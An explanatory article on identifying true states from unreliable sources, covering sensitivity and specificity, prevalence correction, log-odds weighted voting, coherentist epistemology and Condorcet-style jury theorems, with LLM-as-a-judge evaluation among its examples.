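# Identifying a state of the world from unreliable reports

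## The problem: what reports that may be wrong can reveal

Identifying a state of the world from unreliable reports means working out a fact from witnesses, medical tests, voters or computer programs when any of them may be wrong. Epidemiologists face this problem when no perfect test for a disease exists. AI developers face it when they use one language model to grade the answers of another. Computer scientists call it truth discovery, and *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) illustrates it with the height of Mount Everest. Search results gave 29,035, 29,002 and 29,029 feet. The most common figure was 29,035, but the survey takes Wikipedia's 29,029 as correct. Giving more weight to reliable sources would help, but usually nobody knows beforehand which sources are reliable, so one has to infer that from the same conflicting reports.

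Sometimes no inference of this kind can succeed. Suppose a question has a fixed yes-or-no answer, and a source answers it repeatedly and independently, saying yes 70% of the time. The answer could be yes and the source right 70% of the time, or the answer could be no and the source right 30% of the time. A sequence of n reports with k yeses has probability 0.7^k × 0.3^(n−k) in both cases, so by Bayes' theorem the reports leave everyone's opinion about the answer unchanged. A million reports would be enough to estimate the 70% figure to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but they would still provide no evidence about the answer.

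Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, study a general form of this difficulty. An observer can identify the state from a signal's long-run frequency only if the frequencies they think possible in one state do not overlap with those they think possible in the other. Standard models guarantee this by assuming that a given signal appears more than half the time in one state and less than half the time in the other. Without a restriction of this kind, the observer can't even be sure which state the signal supports. For example, detecting radioactive residue at three sites looks like strong evidence of a covert weapons programme, but detecting it at every site in the country would make most people suspect the measurements.

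### Identifiability and estimation

Here, a world is a complete description of the facts and of how the sources err. Two worlds are observationally equivalent if they produce the same probability distribution of reports. *Revisiting identification concepts in Bayesian analysis* (2021) defines a quantity as identified if it has the same value in any two observationally equivalent worlds. The answer in the 70% example is not identified, because it differs between two equivalent worlds.

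Identifiability is a property of particular quantities. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines it so that one can ask about a single feature of a world while leaving everything else about it open. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Temporal Observation Protocols* (2026) uses the same kind of criterion and adds that no amount of further sampling under the same protocol can distinguish equivalent worlds. But a different kind of observation, such as a trusted check on a few answers, may distinguish them.

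Identification is separate from estimation, which concerns finite data. The economist Tjalling Koopmans, whom Basse and Bojinov credit with coining the word "identifiability" in 1949, distinguished the problems caused by sampling variation from the limits that remain "even from an infinite number of observations". An identifiable quantity can still require more data than anyone could collect. If the quantity is not identifiable, extra data only give a more precise estimate of something else.

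### States, sources and errors

The *state* is the fact to be found, and it doesn't depend on what anyone reports about it. A *case* is one instance with its own state, such as a patient, a claim, or an answer from an AI system. A *source* is anything that reports on the state. When states are yes-or-no, the *prevalence* is the share of cases in which the state is yes.

A source's *error matrix* lists the probability of each report in each state. For yes-or-no reports about a yes-or-no state, two numbers determine the whole matrix. *Sensitivity* is the probability that the source reports yes when the state is yes, and *specificity* is the probability that it reports no when the state is no. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of reviews of scientific papers, describes a calibration set of 164 pairs of items from different reviewers, which GPT-5.4 had to classify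 as similar or not similar. The model correctly classified 61 of the 70 similar pairs and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, so its sensitivity to similarity was 0.871 and its specificity was 0.968.

*Ranking and combining multiple predictors without labeled data* (Parisi, Strino and colleagues, 2013) ranks sources by *balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity. Plain accuracy can make a useless source look better than it is. If 60% of claims are true, a source that says yes to everything is right 60% of the time, but its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0, so its balanced accuracy is 0.5. A report from a source with a balanced accuracy of 0.5 carries no information about the state.

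The running example from here on has three sources, A, B and C, which judge a large collection of claims, 60% of them true.

| Source | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | Share of claims it calls true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.85 | 62% |
| B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.75 | 60% |
| C | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.65 | 58% |

The last column follows from a formula that Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, give for medical tests, and that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies to language models:

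share of yes = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

For A this is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.62. Rearranged, the formula becomes

share of yes = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × prevalence + (1 − specificity)

so the share of yes is a straight-line function of prevalence. If the slope is not zero, anyone who knows the error matrix can work backwards from the share of yes to the prevalence. For A the slope is 0.7, and (0.62 − 0.2) / 0.7 returns 0.6. An error matrix that permits this reversal is *invertible*. The slope equals the determinant of the two-by-two matrix, and it also equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1, so a yes-or-no error matrix is invertible whenever the balanced accuracy differs from 0.5. A source below 0.5 qualifies too: anyone who knows that it is usually wrong can read its reports in reverse.

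The simplest failure is a judge that marks every response correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) points out that its score is 100% whatever the true accuracy. Near-failures also matter, but as a problem of estimation rather than identification. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that corrections become unstable when the slope, known in medical statistics as Youden's J, is small. With a balanced accuracy of 0.51, the slope is 0.02, so an error of one percentage point in the share of yes becomes an error of fifty points in the estimated prevalence.

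Two sources are *conditionally independent* if, once the state is known, learning one source's report doesn't change the probability of the other's. If A and B are conditionally independent, they both say yes to a true claim with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Their reports are still correlated over the whole collection, because both respond to the same states. They both say yes to 45.6% of claims, compared with 37.2% for two unrelated sources that say yes as often as A and B do. Parisi and colleagues suggest that advisers who have not communicated, or algorithms built on different principles, may come close to conditional independence. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* reports that it often fails in medicine, because tests may measure the same biomarker or may all work better on severe disease.

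### Different worlds behind the same reports

An observer who sees A's reports but doesn't know its error rates has only one number, the 62% share of yes, to determine three unknowns: the prevalence, A's sensitivity and A's specificity. That share fits a prevalence of 60% with A's actual error rates, but it also fits a prevalence of 10% if A has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.4. Nötzel and Swetly (2014) state in *Deducing Truth from Correlation* the general result that, for a single source of unknown reliability, every prevalence has some error matrix that reproduces the reports.

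Adding a second source still leaves more unknowns than equations. Two yes-or-no sources produce four patterns of reports, and because the four shares must sum to 1, they supply three independent equations. *True versus Apparent Malaria Infection Prevalence* compares these with five unknowns: the prevalence and two error rates for each of two tests. Each row below is a world from the running example in which A and B are conditionally independent, and all three worlds give the same joint distribution of reports, apart from rounding.

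| World | Prevalence | A: sensitivity, specificity | B: sensitivity, specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The running example | 0.60 | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.7 |
| A never errs | 0.62 | 1, 1 | 0.735, 0.621 |
| B never errs | 0.60 | 0.76, 0.59 | 1, 1 |

In each world, both sources say yes to 45.6% of claims, only A to 16.4%, only B to 14.4%, and neither to 23.6%, so an observer with unlimited data cannot even tell which source is better. Nötzel and Swetly use an infallible source in the same way to show that practically every joint distribution of two sources' reports could have come from conditionally independent sources.

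### The case, the prevalence and the error matrix

In the running example, somebody might want to know whether a particular claim is true, what share of all claims is true, or how often each source errs. Knowing one of these is not generally enough to work out the others.

Source B calls 60% of claims true, which is exactly the prevalence, but it is wrong about 24% of all claims. Its errors cancel because it wrongly rejects 12% of the collection and wrongly accepts another 12%. *Quantifying With Only Positive Training Data* (dos Reis, de Sousa and colleagues, 2020) gives a similar example with 1,500 items. A classifier labels 1,000 of them positive, which is the correct number, but 170 of those labels are wrong and it misses 170 real positives, so it classifies only 77% of items correctly. Estimating prevalence has become a field of its own, called quantification. *LeQua@CLEF2022* (2021),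 which describes a competition in that field, characterises the people who use quantification as interested in the haystack, not the needle.

Knowing the prevalence and the error matrix may not be enough to determine the state of an individual case. Lewis and Torgerson consider a British farm with 118 cattle, one of which had tested positive for bovine tuberculosis. Allowing for the errors of that first test, they estimate the prevalence in the herd at 0.96%. The remaining animals are then given a second test, with a sensitivity of 0.909 and a specificity of 0.965. An animal that tests positive on the second test has tuberculosis with a probability of only 0.201, because healthy animals so outnumber infected ones that even a low false-positive rate produces most of the positives.

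The prevalence does not determine the error rates either. An observer who knows that 60% of claims are true and that A accepts 62% of all claims cannot tell whether A is a good source, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, or a poor one, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.5.

Singleton and Booth (2024), in *Truth-tracking with Non-expert Information Sources*, find the same separation in a logical model without probabilities. Each source reports everything that its expertise does not rule out. Suppose a doctor can tell whether a patient has at least one of two conditions, p and q, while a technician can test only for p. If a patient has only q, the doctor rules out "neither" and the technician rules out p, which leaves q as the diagnosis. If a second patient has both conditions, the reports establish p but leave q open. These reports are still useful, because combined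 with those on the first patient they reveal exactly which distinctions the technician can make.

The exception is that anyone who has the reports and knows the state of every case can find the prevalence and the error matrices by counting.

### Assumptions that rule worlds out

Reports alone are consistent with too many possible worlds, so other information is needed to rule some out. Known error rates do this directly. If the source in the 70% example has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.7, it would say yes only 30% of the time when the answer is no, so the answer must be yes. But the rates for the cases at hand are hard to know. Lewis and Torgerson stress that a test's accuracy depends on the population, and they advise considerable caution with manufacturers' figures. The same concern applies to GPT-5.4's scores in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, where the correction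 assumes that rates measured on 164 pairs hold across 65,704.

Researchers usually measure those rates with verified answers, which are cases whose state a trusted check has established. Verified answers make the counting described above possible on a small sample, but the results depend on what the check counts as correct. Lee and colleagues define a correct response as one that humans judge correct, so their method recovers the rate of human approval and would miss a mistake that the human graders share.

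Relying on independence between sources requires neither known rates nor verified answers, but it does require many cases with differing states. It doesn't help in the 70% example, where the question is fixed. Even with a hundred independent sources, each source's frequency of yes would be consistent with either answer. Across many cases, agreement between sources gives information about their reliability. Nötzel and Swetly prove that three conditionally independent sources with invertible error matrices are enough to recover the prevalence if both states occur, but only up to label swapping, which renames the states without changing the distribution of reports.

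To remove that last ambiguity, Parisi and colleagues assume that most sources are better than random. This assumption is weak when there are many cases, because it requires only a balanced accuracy above 0.5. For a single fixed question, it has to be stronger. A source with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.3 has a balanced accuracy of 0.6, which is better than chance, yet it says yes 70% of the time when the answer is no. We can conclude from the 70% that the answer is yes only if we assume that the source is right more than half the time both when the answer is yes and when it is no.

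## Inference when the sources' error rates are known or assumed

An observer who knows the prevalence and every source's error matrix can calculate the probability that a particular claim is true. Suppose A and B call a claim true and C calls it false. If the sources are conditionally independent, the share of all claims that are true and receive these three reports is

0.6 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.1296

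and the share that are false and receive the same reports is

0.4 × 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.0144

Among claims with this pattern of reports, the fraction that are true is 0.1296 / (0.1296 + 0.0144) = 0.9. This is the claim's *posterior* probability, its probability given the reports.

The calculation is simpler in odds. Before any report, the odds that a claim is true are 0.6 to 0.4, or 1.5. Each report multiplies the odds by its *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of that report if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. The ratio is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5 for A's yes, 0.8/0.3 = 2.67 for B's yes, and 0.3/0.6 = 0.5 for C's no. Multiplying the initial odds by all three ratios gives odds of 9 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.9. This method depends on conditional independence. Without it, the observer would need B's ratio for claims that A had accepted.

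| A | B | C | Share of claims | Posterior probability of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 31.2% | 0.97 |
| yes | yes | no | 14.4% | 0.90 |
| yes | no | yes | 9.8% | 0.77 |
| yes | no | no | 6.6% | 0.49 |
| no | yes | yes | 7.2% | 0.47 |
| no | yes | no | 7.2% | 0.20 |
| no | no | yes | 9.8% | 0.09 |
| no | no | no | 13.8% | 0.03 |

When A rejects a claim that B and C accept, the claim is probably false, because A's no divides the odds by 8 and the two yeses multiply them by only 4.67. Always choosing the more probable state gives the right answer for 86.1% of claims, compared with 86% for A alone and 85.6% for a simple majority. B and C barely improve accuracy, but they separate the claims that are almost certainly true from those that remain open, which matters when one kind of mistake is worse than the other. If accepting a false claim is four times as bad as rejecting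 a true one, it makes sense to accept only claims with a posterior above 0.8. This threshold excludes a claim that A and C accept but B rejects.

### How much weight each vote deserves

Some sources are equally accurate in both states. If such a source is right with probability p, its yes multiplies the odds by p/(1−p) and its no divides them by the same number. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each vote adds or subtracts a weight of

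log(p/(1−p))

When the two answers are equally likely beforehand and the two mistakes are equally bad, the best choice is the answer whose supporters have the larger total weight. A source with p = 0.5 has zero weight, and a source that is usually wrong has negative weight.

The economists Nitzan and Paroush derived this rule in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (1982). *The Significance of Independent Decisions in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* lists its conditions: the voters have known abilities, share the same preferences, and vote independently on two symmetric alternatives. One of the 1982 paper's examples is a firm run by the heads of production, marketing and personnel. Suppose the head of production is right 90% of the time and the other two 70% of the time. Their weights, using natural logarithms, are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.85, so the firm should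 follow the head of production even when both colleagues disagree. If the head of production were right only 80% of the time, that weight would fall to 1.39. Any two heads would then outweigh the third, so the rule would give the same result as a simple majority. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* derives the general conditions under which the two rules coincide.

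Source A's yes and no have different weights because its errors are not symmetric. A yes adds log 4.5 = 1.50 and a no subtracts log 8 = 2.08. In *A General Theorem and Eight Corollaries in Search of a Correct Decision*, the best rule depends on the decision maker's preferences and biases as well as the advisers' competence, and it may require more than a bare majority for one of the answers.

### Correcting the share of yes reports

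The posterior calculation needs the prevalence, and one source with known error rates is enough to supply it. Solving the straight-line formula for the share of yes gives

prevalence = (share of yes + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For A this is 0.42/0.7 = 60%, as before. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978), and epidemiologists call it the Rogan-Gladen correction. AI developers now apply it to the scores that AI judges give. The paper showed that the uncorrected frequency of positive tests is a bad estimate of prevalence. In the running example, the uncorrected frequency is close to the true one, but if only 5% of claims were true, A would still call 23.5% of them true.

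With A's error rates, the share of yes reports must lie between 20%, when every claim is false, and 90%, when every claim is true. A share of 15% would give an estimated prevalence of −7%. Ausvet's *Estimated true prevalence and predictive values from survey testing*, an online calculator for survey results, treats estimates below zero or above one as inconsistent with the assumed error rates, although they can also arise by chance in a small sample. A share inside the permitted range does not confirm the rates. Someone who assumed a specificity of 0.9 for A would calculate a prevalence of 0.52/0.8 = 65% and could not detect the mistake from A's reports.

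The method extends to any number of states. In matrix form, the shares of the different reports equal the error matrix times the shares of the different states, so multiplying the report shares by the inverse of the matrix recovers the state shares. Suppose claims can be true, false or undecidable, in proportions t, f and u, and a source labels them with these error rates:

- share labelled true = 0.8t + 0.2f + 0.1u
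- share labelled false = 0.1t + 0.7f + 0.3u
- share labelled undecidable = 0.1t + 0.1f + 0.6u

If the source labels 48% true, 32% false and 20% undecidable, the last equation gives u = 0.2, because t + f = 1 − u. The first equation then gives t = 0.5, so f = 0.3. The solution is unique because the three equations are independent.

None of this determines whether a particular claim is true. The correction subtracts the 8% of claims that A wrongly accepts and adds the 6% that it wrongly rejects, without identifying any of them. A claim that A accepts is true with probability 0.54/0.62 = 0.87, however many claims the observer collects. To judge a claim more reliably, the observer needs more reports on that same claim. A hundred conditionally independent sources as weak as C would give about 70 yeses for a true claim and about 40 for a false one, so the observer could nearly always tell which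 it was.

### Witnesses who may be guessing

An observer is often unsure whether a source knows anything. Suppose a witness knows the truth with probability 0.5 and otherwise picks at random among m answers, all equally likely beforehand. The witness then gives the correct answer with probability 0.5 + 0.5/m and any particular wrong answer with probability 0.5/m. The reported answer therefore has a posterior probability of 0.75 when there are two possible answers and 0.55 when there are ten.

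If a second witness of the same kind independently gives the same answer, the order reverses:

| Possible answers | One report | Two agreeing reports | Three agreeing reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.964 |
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.993 |
| 100 | 0.505 | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

When there are more possible answers, each is less likely at the start, so a single report leaves more doubt. But two witnesses are also less likely to agree by accident. With two answers, both witnesses give the same wrong answer with probability 0.0625 and the right one with probability 0.5625, which is nine times as high. With ten answers, they can agree on any of nine wrong ones, each with probability 0.05² = 0.0025, for a total of 0.0225. The probability that both are right is 0.3025, more than thirteen times as high.

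Agreement between reports is also evidence about the witnesses. A single report doesn't change the probability that its author was guessing, but when two reports match, the probability that a given witness knew the truth rises from 0.5 to 0.6 if there are two possible answers and to 0.85 if there are ten.

These figures assume that guesses spread evenly over the answers. Suppose instead that there are ten suspects and that every witness who doesn't know the culprit names the same notorious suspect. If two witnesses name this suspect, the posterior probability that the suspect is guilty is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25) = 0.31 rather than 0.93, even though the witnesses never spoke to each other.

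### Does agreement create credibility?

Philosophers have debated agreeing witnesses because of coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by how well it fits with a person's other beliefs. C. I. Lewis argued in *An Analysis of Knowledge and Valuation* (1946) that independent witnesses who tell the same story can make it highly probable even if each is rather unreliable. His reason, as in the witness model, was that a false witness could have told any of a very large number of equally possible stories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* explains that Lewis required each report to have some credibility of its own. Laurence BonJour replied in 1985 that Lewis's own example shows that "no antecedent degree of warrant or credibility is required", provided that the witnesses are independent.

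Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, proved Lewis right on this point, generalising an argument by Michael Huemer. He defines reports as independent if each responds directly only to the fact it describes, which is conditional independence. If a report on its own leaves the probability of a claim unchanged, its likelihood ratio is 1. Conditional independence lets the observer multiply the reports' ratios, so any number of such reports together also has a ratio of 1 and leaves the probability unchanged.

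The result depends on how independence is defined. Lewis required only that the reports be independent if the claim is false, which Olsson considers too weak. Suppose a claim has probability 0.5 and two witnesses each say yes half the time, whether or not it is true. They answer independently if the claim is false but always agree if it is true. Each report alone is worthless, but two yeses have probability 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.25 if it is false, so together they raise the claim's probability to 2/3. The evidence comes from how the witnesses' answers are connected, and an observer must know that connection in advance to use it.

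Coherentists have challenged both premises. Huemer (2007), in *Weak Bayesian coherentism*, changed his mind about his earlier argument and derived a condition under which two sources without individual credibility can support what they agree on. In a 2011 paper he proposed that a report lacks credibility if it leaves the claim's probability unchanged when the other witness fails to confirm it. But a report that meets this definition still has some credibility in Lewis's sense. The probability of the claim given only the first report is a weighted average of its probabilities in two cases, one where the second witness confirms the report and one where the second witness doesn't. Without confirmation, the claim keeps its initial probability, and with confirmation, its probability is higher. The average is therefore above the initial probability, which means the first report alone raises the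 probability of the claim.

William Roche takes BonJour to mean that a report without credibility leaves the claim with a probability of 0.5. On that reading BonJour is right, but only because such a report can be informative. In the witness model, one report raises the probability of an answer from 0.1 to 0.55. Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, makes a narrower objection and shows that the results on useless reports don't apply when testimonies also agree on incidental details.

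### The impossibility results

Even if coherence can't create credibility, a more coherent set of reports might still be more likely to be true than a less coherent one, all else being equal. Philosophers call a measure of coherence *truth conducive* if sets that score higher on it are more likely to be true under that condition. One measure of coherence, proposed by Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all the reported claims are true by the product of their separate probabilities. Another, due to David Glass and Olsson, divides the same probability by the probability that at least one of the claims is true.

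Bovens and Hartmann (2004), in *Bayesian Epistemology*, argue that no measure of coherence can be truth conducive in general. They assume equally reliable, conditionally independent sources, each of which reports one claim. Let x be the probability that a source reports its claim if it is false, divided by the probability that it does so if the claim is true. Let a₀ be the probability beforehand that all n claims are true, a₁ that exactly one is false, and so on. After the reports, the probability that all the claims are true is

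a₀ / (a₀ + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₙxⁿ)

Bovens and Hartmann's proof turns on pairs of sets whose order changes with the reliability of the sources. Here is such a pair, with three claims in each set:

| | Set S | Set T |
|---|---|---|
| All true | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Exactly one false | 0.2 | 0 |
| Exactly two false | 0 | 0.8 |
| All false | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Probability of all true after the reports, x = 0.1 | 0.83 | 0.93 |
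| Probability of all true after the reports, x = 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.32 |

If the probabilities are spread evenly over the claims, S is more coherent than T by both Shogenji's measure (7.9 against 2.0) and Glass and Olsson's (0.33 against 0.11). But when the sources are reliable (x = 0.1), T is more likely to be true. Two or more reliable sources are very unlikely to be wrong together, so the main danger is a single false claim, which is possible only in S. When the sources are weak (x = 0.5), two wrong reports in the same set are more likely, and T's probability of 0.8 that exactly two claims are false makes it less likely to be true than S. A measure that ranks either set higher therefore gives the wrong order for one of these values of x.

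Olsson published a different proof in *Against Coherence* (2005). In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's outline of the proof, two witnesses make the same report, and the prior probability of that report varies. In the witness model, when each witness knows the truth with probability 0.5, the posterior is 0.93 for agreement on one of ten answers and 0.90 for agreement on one of two. When each knows the truth with probability 0.2, the posteriors are 0.58 and 0.69. Whichever agreement a measure scores as more coherent, that agreement is less likely to be true than the other at some level of reliability. The only exceptions are measures that give all cases of full agreement the same score.

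Both proofs grant the coherentist that the sources are independent and that each has some credibility. They also assume that coherence depends only on the probabilities of the reported claims, not on the sources' reliability. Bovens and Hartmann hold fixed the sources' reliability and the prior probability that all the claims are true, while Olsson holds fixed only the prior probability that a witness is reliable.

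Schupbach (2007), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Bayesian Coherentism*, objects to Bovens and Hartmann's choice of conditions and shows that other plausible conditions avoid their result. The coherentist must still justify the new conditions on grounds other than that they avoid the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that holding more and more factors fixed could eventually make coherence truth conducive by definition.

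Bovens and Hartmann give up the idea that any two sets can be compared for coherence. In *Solving the Riddle of Coherence* (2003), they divide the boost in confidence that a set of reports provides by the boost that equally probable reports in complete agreement would provide. One set is more coherent than another only if its ratio is at least as high at every level of reliability. On their account, the information that a pet called Tweety is a bird and can't fly becomes more coherent when a third source adds that Tweety is a penguin. For sets such as S and T, they hold that neither is more coherent.

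One can also accept the theorems and claim less for coherence. Angere (2007), in *The defeasible nature of coherentist justification*, finds that several measures of coherence are fallible indicators of probability, and his computer simulations suggest that the more coherent set is usually also more probable. This is a useful rule of thumb, but how often it works depends on which cases people actually meet.

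Coherence may also be better evidence that the sources are reliable than that their claims are true. Suppose each witness knows the truth with probability 0.2. If the witnesses agree on one of two possible answers, the probability that a given witness knew the truth rises to 0.23. If they agree on one of ten, it rises to 0.41, although the agreed answer is less likely to be correct than with two. Olsson and Stefan Schubert proved in 2007 that, in a simple case of this kind, greater coherence on some measures implies more reliable sources. Schubert later showed that no measure has this property in general.

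Lewis thought that a person who knew only that their memories had some positive credibility could rely on them once they agreed well enough. Olsson objects that how much agreement is enough depends on how credible the memories were initially, which Lewis said nobody could determine. With ten possible answers, two agreeing witnesses are enough for a posterior above 0.9 if each knows the truth with probability 0.5. If that probability is 0.2, it takes four witnesses, and if it is 0.05, eleven.

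## Majority voting: when a large group finds the right answer

Unlike weighted voting, a simple majority vote does not require anyone to know how reliable each source is. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, proved a result about majority votes on questions with two possible answers. If voters are right or wrong independently of one another, and each is right with the same probability p, which is greater than 1/2, then the probability that the majority is right rises with the size of the group and approaches 1. The group size is assumed to be odd, to avoid ties.

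The limit follows from the law of large numbers. Each vote is independently correct with probability p, so in a large group the share of correct votes is almost certain to be close to p. If p is 0.6, the majority is wrong only when that share is at least ten percentage points below p, and the probability of this shrinks to zero as the group grows.

Adding two voters to an odd-sized group shows why the probability of a correct majority keeps rising as the group grows. The new voters can change the result only if it was decided by a single vote. They correct a wrong result if the deciding voter was wrong and both newcomers are right, which has probability (1−p)p². They overturn a right result if the deciding voter was right and both newcomers are wrong, which has probability p(1−p)². The first probability is larger whenever p is above 1/2.

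| Accuracy of each voter | 3 voters | 11 voters | 101 voters | 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.648 | 0.753 | 0.979 | over 0.9999 |
| 0.51 | 0.515 | 0.527 | 0.580 | 0.977 |
| 0.40 | 0.352 | 0.247 | 0.021 | under 0.0001 |

By the same arithmetic, a larger group is more likely to be wrong when each voter is right less than half the time. If each voter is right 40% of the time, the majority in a group of 101 is wrong 97.9% of the time, so a single voter is more reliable than the group.

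When the state varies from case to case, majority voting needs voters who are better than chance in both states. Suppose every voter has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.3, and 60% of claims are true, as in the running example. A single voter is right about 66% of claims. A large group is right about only 60%, because 70% of its members accept even the false claims, so the majority calls every claim true. An observer who knew these rates could fix this by accepting a claim only when more than 80% of the group says yes.

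Independence is also a strong assumption, since voters often share evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) weaken it and conclude that large crowds are fallible but still better than small groups. The theorem also assumes that people vote for the answer they believe is correct, but even a juror who wants the correct verdict may have reason to vote differently.

### Voters of unequal ability

Voters need not be equally good. If they are independent and their average accuracy stays above 1/2 by some fixed margin, the majority still becomes certain to be right in the limit, even if many individuals are worse than chance. Daniel Berend and Jacob Paroush found the exact condition in 1998. As Romaniega Sancho (2021), in *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, presents it, the majority's accuracy tends to 1 if

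(p₁ + … + pₙ − n/2) / √(p₁(1−p₁) + … + pₙ(1−pₙ))

grows without bound as voters join. The numerator is the expected number of correct votes beyond half, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the number of correct votes. The expected surplus therefore has to outgrow the random variation. The only other way to succeed is for more than half of the voters to be infallible.

A large group's majority vote can be little better than a coin toss even if every voter is right more than half the time. Suppose voters are numbered from 2 upwards and voter i has an accuracy of 1/2 + 1/i. Voter 2 is always right, voter 3 is right 83% of the time, and voter 1,000 is right 50.1% of the time. With n voters, the expected margin of correct votes over incorrect ones grows only as fast as the logarithm of n, while its standard deviation grows as √n. The probability that the majority is right is 0.96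 for the first three voters, 0.80 for the first 101, 0.57 for the first 10,001, and 0.51 for the first million, and it approaches 0.5 as the group grows.

Average accuracy tends to 1/2 in this sequence, but that alone does not make the majority fail. Suppose the accuracy of voter i is 1/2 + 1/(2∛i), so that the thousandth voter is right 55% of the time and the millionth 50.5%. The average again tends to 1/2, but the surplus now grows faster than the standard deviation, so the majority's accuracy tends to 1. Romaniega Sancho proves this for a family of such sequences.

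With unequal voters, a larger group can also be worse than a smaller one. In one of Romaniega Sancho's examples, two voters have an accuracy of 0.9 and three have an accuracy of 0.6. A simple majority of the five is right with probability 0.877, so either of the two experts would do better alone. The three weaker voters still help if they decide only when the experts disagree, as they do under log-odds weighting, which raises the probability to 0.927. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) notes that when newcomers are much weaker, accuracy may decline at first as the group grows. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, one way to restore the benefit of size is to draw each group afresh from the population, so that larger groups aren't formed by adding ever weaker voters.

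Two groups with the same average accuracy can differ considerably in how often their majority is right. Three voters who each have an accuracy of 0.6 reach the right majority with probability 0.648. If two have an accuracy of 0.9 and the third is always wrong, the average is still 0.6, but the majority is right with probability 0.81. *More, better or different?* (2024) credits Wassily Hoeffding with finding which mix of accuracies gives the best majority for a given average, and explains that the strong members' influence can outweigh that of the weak ones. It doesn't always, since one infallible voter and two with an accuracy of 0.4 also average 0.6, but their majority is right with probability 0.64, slightly less than for three equal voters.

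### More than two answers

When there are more than two possible answers, a large group can find the right one even if each voter is usually wrong. Christian List and Robert Goodin showed in 2001 that the option with the most votes in a large group is almost certain to be correct if voters choose independently and with the same probabilities, and each is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. Suppose each voter chooses the correct option with probability 0.4 and each of two wrong options with probability 0.3. Among 1,000 voters, the correct option leads each rival by 100 votes on average, with a standard deviation of about 26, and the chance that it fails to win is less than one in 5,000.

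These probabilities would arise if one voter in ten knew the answer and the rest guessed evenly among the three options. The guesses split about equally among the options, so the voters who know the answer decide the result. If the guessers all chose the same wrong option, it would win with about 90% of the vote.

The result also depends on how the question is put. If the same voters were asked to accept or reject the correct option on its own, and each accepted it only if it was their first choice, 60% would reject it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a panel asked whether global temperature will rise by 2.3 degrees. Even if it will, the evidence may fit nearby figures just as well, so competent experts would probably say no. It is therefore hard to defend the assumption that voters are right more than half the time, whichever answer is true, when one answer is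 very specific and the other covers everything else.

### Rankings

Sometimes the state is an order, such as the true ranking of several job candidates by ability, and each vote is an attempt to reproduce it. Condorcet proposed a noise model for this case, meaning a rule for how votes depart from the truth. A voter compares every pair of alternatives and gets each comparison right with probability p > 1/2, independently of the others. If the results form a cycle, such as a above b, b above c and c above a, the voter starts again. Statisticians now usually name the model after Colin Mallows. The probability of a vote is proportional to

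((1−p)/p)^d

where d is the number of pairs that the vote orders differently from the true ranking.

The best estimate of the truth is the *maximum likelihood* ranking, the one that makes the observed votes most probable. In this model, it is the ranking that disagrees least with the votes, counting disagreements over all voters and pairs. Choosing this ranking is known as the Kemeny rule. In *When Do Noisy Votes Reveal the Truth?*, Caragiannis, Procaccia and Shah (2015) credit H. P. Young's 1988 work with giving it due recognition, two centuries after Condorcet.

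Suppose four voters choose the order a, b, c, three choose b, c, a, and two choose c, a, b. Majorities prefer a to b by 6 to 3, b to c by 7 to 2, and c to a by 5 to 4, which forms a cycle. The order a, b, c has 10 disagreements with the votes, and the next-best order, b, c, a, has 12. With p = 0.6, each disagreement divides the likelihood by 1.5, so the votes are 1.5² = 2.25 times as probable if the true order is a, b, c than if it is b, c, a. The Kemeny rule therefore selects a, b, c, which implies that the narrow majority for c over a is mistaken.

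Caragiannis and colleagues ask how many votes a rule needs to recover the whole ranking. They consider every rule, including the Kemeny rule, that returns a ranking whenever a majority agrees with it on every pair. For m alternatives and a permitted error probability ε, the number of votes these rules need grows only in proportion to ln(m/ε), and no rule can improve on that growth rate. The required number grows this slowly because the probability of a wrong majority on any one pair falls exponentially with the number of votes, while the number of pairs grows only as the square of m. With p = 0.6, a standard bound of this kind guarantees the correct ranking with 95% probability from 341 votes for ten alternatives and 576 for a hundred.

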